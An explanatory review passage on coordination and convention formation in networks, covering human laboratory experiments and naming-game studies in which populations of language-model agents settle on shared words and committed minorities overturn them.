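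Mäs and Nax (2016), in *A behavioral study of "noise" in coordination games*, analysed mistakes in another laboratory experiment on networks. They found that 96 per cent of decisions were myopic best responses. Mistakes were less frequent when they reduced the player's payoff more, which supports logit response over the assumption of Kandori, Mailath and Rob that all mistakes are equally likely. The high overall rate of best responses is compatible with frequent mistakes at a border, because nearly every choice is easy in a group that has settled on one action.

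Mäs and Nax found little evidence that deviations were clustered in time or among neighbours. The theory treats mistakes as independent, and clustered mistakes would make large changes much more likely than it implies. However, some people deviated more often than others, and deviations depended on recent payoffs in a way that suggested trial and error. Models in which everyone errs at the same fixed rate leave out both patterns.

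### Cliques, small worlds and unknown networks

Cassar (2007), in *Coordination and cooperation in local, random and small world networks*, tested networks closer to real social ties. Eighteen people played for about eighty rounds on a ring, a random graph or a small-world network, with an average of four neighbours each. Groups tended to coordinate on the payoff-dominant action on all three networks, and people chose it significantly more often on small-world networks. The safe action had a threshold of 1/3, so myopic best responses from a mixed start would usually have favoured the safe action.

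Antonioni, Cacault and colleagues (2013), in *Coordination on Networks*, consider the differences between Cassar's networks small and doubt that they are statistically reliable, since the experiment had only ten runs. In their own experiment, groups of twenty played an equivalent game, and each person had five neighbours. One kind of network consisted of four cliques of five, with each player also linked to one person outside the clique, and the other kind was a random graph. Four groups played 30 rounds on each of four networks, two of each kind.

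Antonioni and colleagues had used simulations to choose payoffs that would make the two networks behave as differently as possible. Each clique is 4/5-cohesive, so at q = 1/3 its members can all keep playing either action whatever players outside the clique do. When 85 per cent of the simulated best-response players started on action 0, as in the laboratory, about 31 per cent fewer ended up on that action in the random graph than in the network of cliques.

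People chose action 0 about equally often on both networks. At least 80 per cent chose it in the first round, and most groups came close to full coordination on it. In three quarters of the cliques, all five members chose action 0 in the final round. But two of the eight clique networks ended up divided, with at least four members of one clique choosing action 0 and at least four members of another choosing action 1. Cohesive groups can therefore sustain a split in the laboratory, but this seldom happens when nearly everyone starts with the same action.

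The probability of choosing action 0 rose gradually with the share of neighbours who used it, without the sudden jump at two thirds that best responses would produce. When Antonioni and colleagues put this measured response into their simulations, the difference they had predicted between the two networks disappeared, because it had depended on players following a sharp threshold.

In two other experiments, the shape of the network did not fully determine the result. My, Willinger and Ziegelmeyer found in 1999 that circles of eight people reached the risk-dominant outcome more often than mixed groups did, but many circles still coordinated on the payoff-dominant action. In 2012, Frey, Corten and Buskens found that most groups of six chose the payoff-dominant equilibrium whatever their network, and did so very quickly if they had played the game before.

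In *Experimental Games on Networks*, Charness, Feri and colleagues (2014) mainly asked whether knowing the network helps people to coordinate. Players could be active or inactive. Activity paid more if more of their neighbours were active, while inactivity was safe whatever the others did. Some groups of five knew which network they were on. In other groups of five, and in all groups of twenty, players knew only their own number of links and the probability of each possible network.

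In the first set of games, the groups of five that knew the network coordinated on the efficient equilibrium, in which players are active. Uncertainty about the network made this much harder. Charness and colleagues ran an additional treatment with only minimal uncertainty, and its results suggested that uncertainty in itself pushes people towards the safe action. Private doubts about payoffs have a similar effect in global games, where they favour the risk-dominant action.

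The experiment also tested the prediction that players who know only their number of links become active once that number is high enough. Participants largely followed this rule, and more of them were active when the network had more links. The payoff from joint activity rose with the number of links, as in Jackson and Yariv's example.

Charness and colleagues also found that people chose the efficient action more often when their neighbours were linked to one another. Antonioni and colleagues found no such effect in their network of cliques, but most of their players started on the efficient action, which left little room for improvement. All these human groups had at most twenty people, so the experiments can't show how waiting times grow in large populations.

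### Agreeing on a name

When two options are equally good, neither convention is risk-dominant or payoff-dominant. Researchers often study this case with the naming game. In each round, two people each propose a name for the same thing without knowing the other's choice. They gain points if the names match and may lose points if they don't. Nobody gets a reward for agreement across the whole population.

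Damon Centola and Andrea Baronchelli reported in 2015 that people settled on a shared name when everyone could meet everyone, but not when they were on a ring-like lattice or a random network with four neighbours each (summarised in Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026, *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*). This fits the theory of games with equally good options, in which local groups can settle on different names and the borders between them move slowly or get stuck.

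In 2018 Centola, Joshua Becker and colleagues studied committed minorities, groups who keep promoting a new name whatever the others do, and so act as seeds that never reconsider. In their experiment, a minority of about 25 per cent could overturn an established convention. Theoretical estimates of this threshold range from 10 to 40 per cent, depending on the models' assumptions.

Players who best-responded to the whole population would not abandon one of two equally good names until half the population used the other. A smaller minority can succeed if people respond only to their last few partners. Suppose that 20 per cent of a large mixed population are committed to a new name, and everyone else uses the name that most of their last five partners used. By chance, about 6 per cent of the others will have heard the new name from at least three of those partners. They switch, which raises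 the new name's share to about 25 per cent. At that share, about 10 per cent of the others will have heard it from at least three of their last five partners, and the share keeps rising until everyone has switched. If only 15 per cent are committed, the share stops at about 20 per cent.

Players in the naming game react to what a few partners said in earlier meetings, and those partners may since have switched to another name. The game is therefore closer to Young's 1993 model, in which players respond to a sample of past choices, and it does not directly test theorems about myopic best responses.

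### Language-model agents in groups of sixteen

In 2025 Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Baronchelli had agents based on large language models play the naming game in mixed populations. The agents reached shared conventions without a leader. Some populations favoured one name though individual agents showed no such preference at first. The committed minority needed to overturn a convention ranged from 2 to 67 per cent of the population, depending on the model.

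Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, placed 16 copies of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on networks where each had three neighbours. When two neighbours met, each chose one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. The agents remembered their last 2, 5 or 10 meetings. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert did 18 runs for each memory length on each of eight networks, and each run lasted 1,600 meetings, or about 200 per agent.

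Four of the networks had short paths and little clustering. The other four, which Mehdizadeh and Hilbert call centralised, had longer paths or tight local clusters. Neighbours usually came to agree in both kinds of network, but more letters stayed in use in the centralised ones. A cluster can keep its own letter if every member has at least two of their three neighbours inside it, so disagreement across the network can last even when most meetings succeed.

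The effect of memory on speed depended on the network.

| Network | Memory | Meetings until the number of letters settled | Successful meetings at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decentralised | 2 | 419 | 99.6% |
| Decentralised | 10 | 615 | 85.2% |
| Centralised | 2 | 926 | 94.2% |
| Centralised | 10 | 190 | 89.1% |

A network has settled when the number of letters in use is stable, even if more than one remains. On both kinds of network, longer memory left more letters in use. With long memories, clusters quickly committed to their own letters and stayed divided. The decentralised networks came closest to a single convention when memories were short.

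Agents that connected different parts of a network had fewer successful meetings than others on the same network, probably because their neighbours used different letters. This disadvantage was larger with memories of 5 or 10 than with a memory of 2. Agents whose neighbours were linked to one another did better, and longer memory increased their advantage.

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert compared the agents' choices with two simple learning rules. In fictitious play, an agent best-responds to how often its partners chose each option in the past, which in this game means picking the letter that partners have used most often in the agent's memory. In reinforcement learning, an agent favours options that have earned it high payoffs. Fictitious play fitted the choices better at every memory length, so the agents came close to best-responding to their partners' past choices.

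Only Gemini 2.0 Flash played the full game. When Mehdizadeh and Hilbert presented 240 of its decisions to two other models, Claude Haiku 4.5 made the same choice in 95 per cent of cases and GPT-4o-mini in 94 per cent. Populations of those models might still behave differently, because small differences in individual choices can add up over many rounds.

### From 1,000 to 100,000 agents

Querying a language model at every meeting is too expensive for large populations. Passaro and colleagues therefore used choice rules that Ariel Flint and colleagues had extracted from four models: Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o, QwQ-32B and Phi-4. For each of the 1,365 possible memories of up to five meetings, a rule gives the probability that an agent will choose each of two words. In earlier tests, populations using these rules behaved much like populations of the models themselves.

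The eleven word pairs, such as she/he and tall/short, came from a set of sentences used to measure stereotypes. All agents started with empty memories. Passaro and colleagues placed populations of 1,000 to 100,000 agents on four kinds of network. With 10,000 agents, these were:

- a fully connected network, in which anyone can meet anyone;
- an uneven network with an average of 8.6 neighbours per agent and a few highly connected hubs;
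- a more even network with an average of 4.8 neighbours;
- a random network in which everyone has exactly four neighbours.

Each round had as many meetings as there were agents, and a population could play up to 100,000 rounds. It reached agreement when more than 98 per cent of recent meetings succeeded. Most conditions had 1,000 runs, but those with 100,000 agents had 300.

With three of the four models, agents reached agreement fastest in the fully connected network and slowest in the random network with four neighbours per agent. With QwQ-32B, agreement took between 1.3 and 12.2 times as long in that random network as in the fully connected one, depending on the word pair. With 16 neighbours per agent, it took at most 1.8 times as long, and with 256 the difference almost vanished. Llama did not follow this pattern, and for three word pairs its order was reversed.

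These results are compatible with Ellison's finding that local interaction can help a population leave an established convention faster. The agents here started without a convention, and groups of neighbours on a sparse network may settle on different words and then have to resolve the disagreement.

Passaro and colleagues tested whether lasting ties slow agreement in this way by comparing the uneven network with a version in which all links were reshuffled before every meeting. Each agent kept the same number of links but not the same partners. Reshuffling shortened the typical time to agreement by 14 per cent and the time in the ten slowest cases by 45 per cent.

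The winning word did not depend on the network in 40 of 42 combinations of model and word pair, excluding two Llama pairs that often failed to reach agreement. Both exceptions involved GPT-4o. With 10,000 agents, "she" won every run on the fully connected network, where everyone could meet everyone, while "he" won 95 per cent of runs on the random network. For tall/short, "tall" won at least 99.5 per cent of runs on the fully connected network, but "short" won at least 94.5 per cent on the random network. These reversals became stronger as populations grew, so they were not due to small population size.

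In a coordination game with logit response, the network's shape cannot change which convention has the higher potential. This is not guaranteed under the agents' choice rules, because an agent's probability of choosing a word depends on everything in its memory. An agent on a sparse network keeps meeting the same few partners, so its memories will probably differ from those of an agent in a mixed population.

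Lasting ties made agreement possible for "young" and "old", one of the two word pairs that Passaro and colleagues left out. Populations of 1,000 or more Llama agents never agreed on either word when everyone could meet everyone. They agreed in every run on the more even network and on the random network, where the median time was 64 to 79 rounds. They never agreed when Passaro and colleagues reshuffled the links. For the other pair, "more" and "less", agents agreed only on the random network with 1,000 agents, and only in a tenth of the runs.

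### Overturning an established word

Passaro and colleagues then measured how many committed agents it takes to replace an established word in a population of 10,000. The committed agents always used the other word, and everyone else started with a memory full of successful meetings in which both agents used the established word. They defined the critical share as the smallest share of committed agents at which the population switched in at least half of 200 runs.

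Where the committed agents sit in the network makes a large difference.

| Position of committed agents | Median critical share, uneven network | Median critical share, more even network |
|---|---|---|
| Hubs | 3% | 6% |
| Random | 16% | 13% |
| Agents with few links | 35% | 15% |

On the uneven network, the three shares of agents differ in size but have similar proportions of all link ends. Hubs with at least 36 links make up 2.5 per cent of the agents and have 55 links on average, compared with 8.6 for the whole network, so they have about 0.025 × 55/8.6, or 16 per cent, of link ends. The 35 per cent of agents with the fewest links have four or five each, or about 17 per cent of link ends. A random 16 per cent of agents has about 16 per cent of link ends. On the more even network, the figure is about 13 per cent for all three positions.

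So in the typical case, the outcome depends on the share of link ends that committed agents hold, which determines how often other agents meet them. Kreindler and Young's bounds for irregular networks also weight each adopter by its number of links. When a convention first formed, hubs reached a given rate of successful meetings slightly earlier than other agents because they were better connected. By that time, they had typically taken part in about eight times as many meetings as agents with few links.

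The results behind these medians vary widely between models and word pairs. Some Llama conventions collapsed without any committed agents, while in other cases the population switched only if at least 95 per cent of agents were committed. Overturning the word that had won in mixed populations (the preferred word) usually took a larger share of committed agents than overturning its rival. The next table gives median critical shares with committed agents placed at random.

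| Model | Established word | Random network, four neighbours | Fully connected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | preferred | 12% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | other | 5% | 10% |
| Phi-4 | preferred | 13% | 29% |
| Phi-4 | other | 10% | 26% |
| QwQ-32B | preferred | 42% | 44% |
| QwQ-32B | other | 7% | 23% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | preferred | 31% | 24% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | other | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Conventions were easier to overturn on sparse networks for GPT-4o and Phi-4, and for QwQ-32B when the established word was not the preferred one. This agrees with the theory that conventions are harder to overturn in mixed populations. Tests in such populations can therefore overstate how well a group of agents would resist a committed minority. Llama again differed, since its preferred words were harder to overturn on the random network.

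The four models date from 2024 and early 2025, and later models may follow different choice rules. Passaro and colleagues also fixed the memory at five meetings and the number of words at two. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert's results suggest that memory length could change the outcome. In a separate study, Flint and colleagues found that a larger set of words can let a group move indirectly from one convention to another, which changes how many committed agents are needed.
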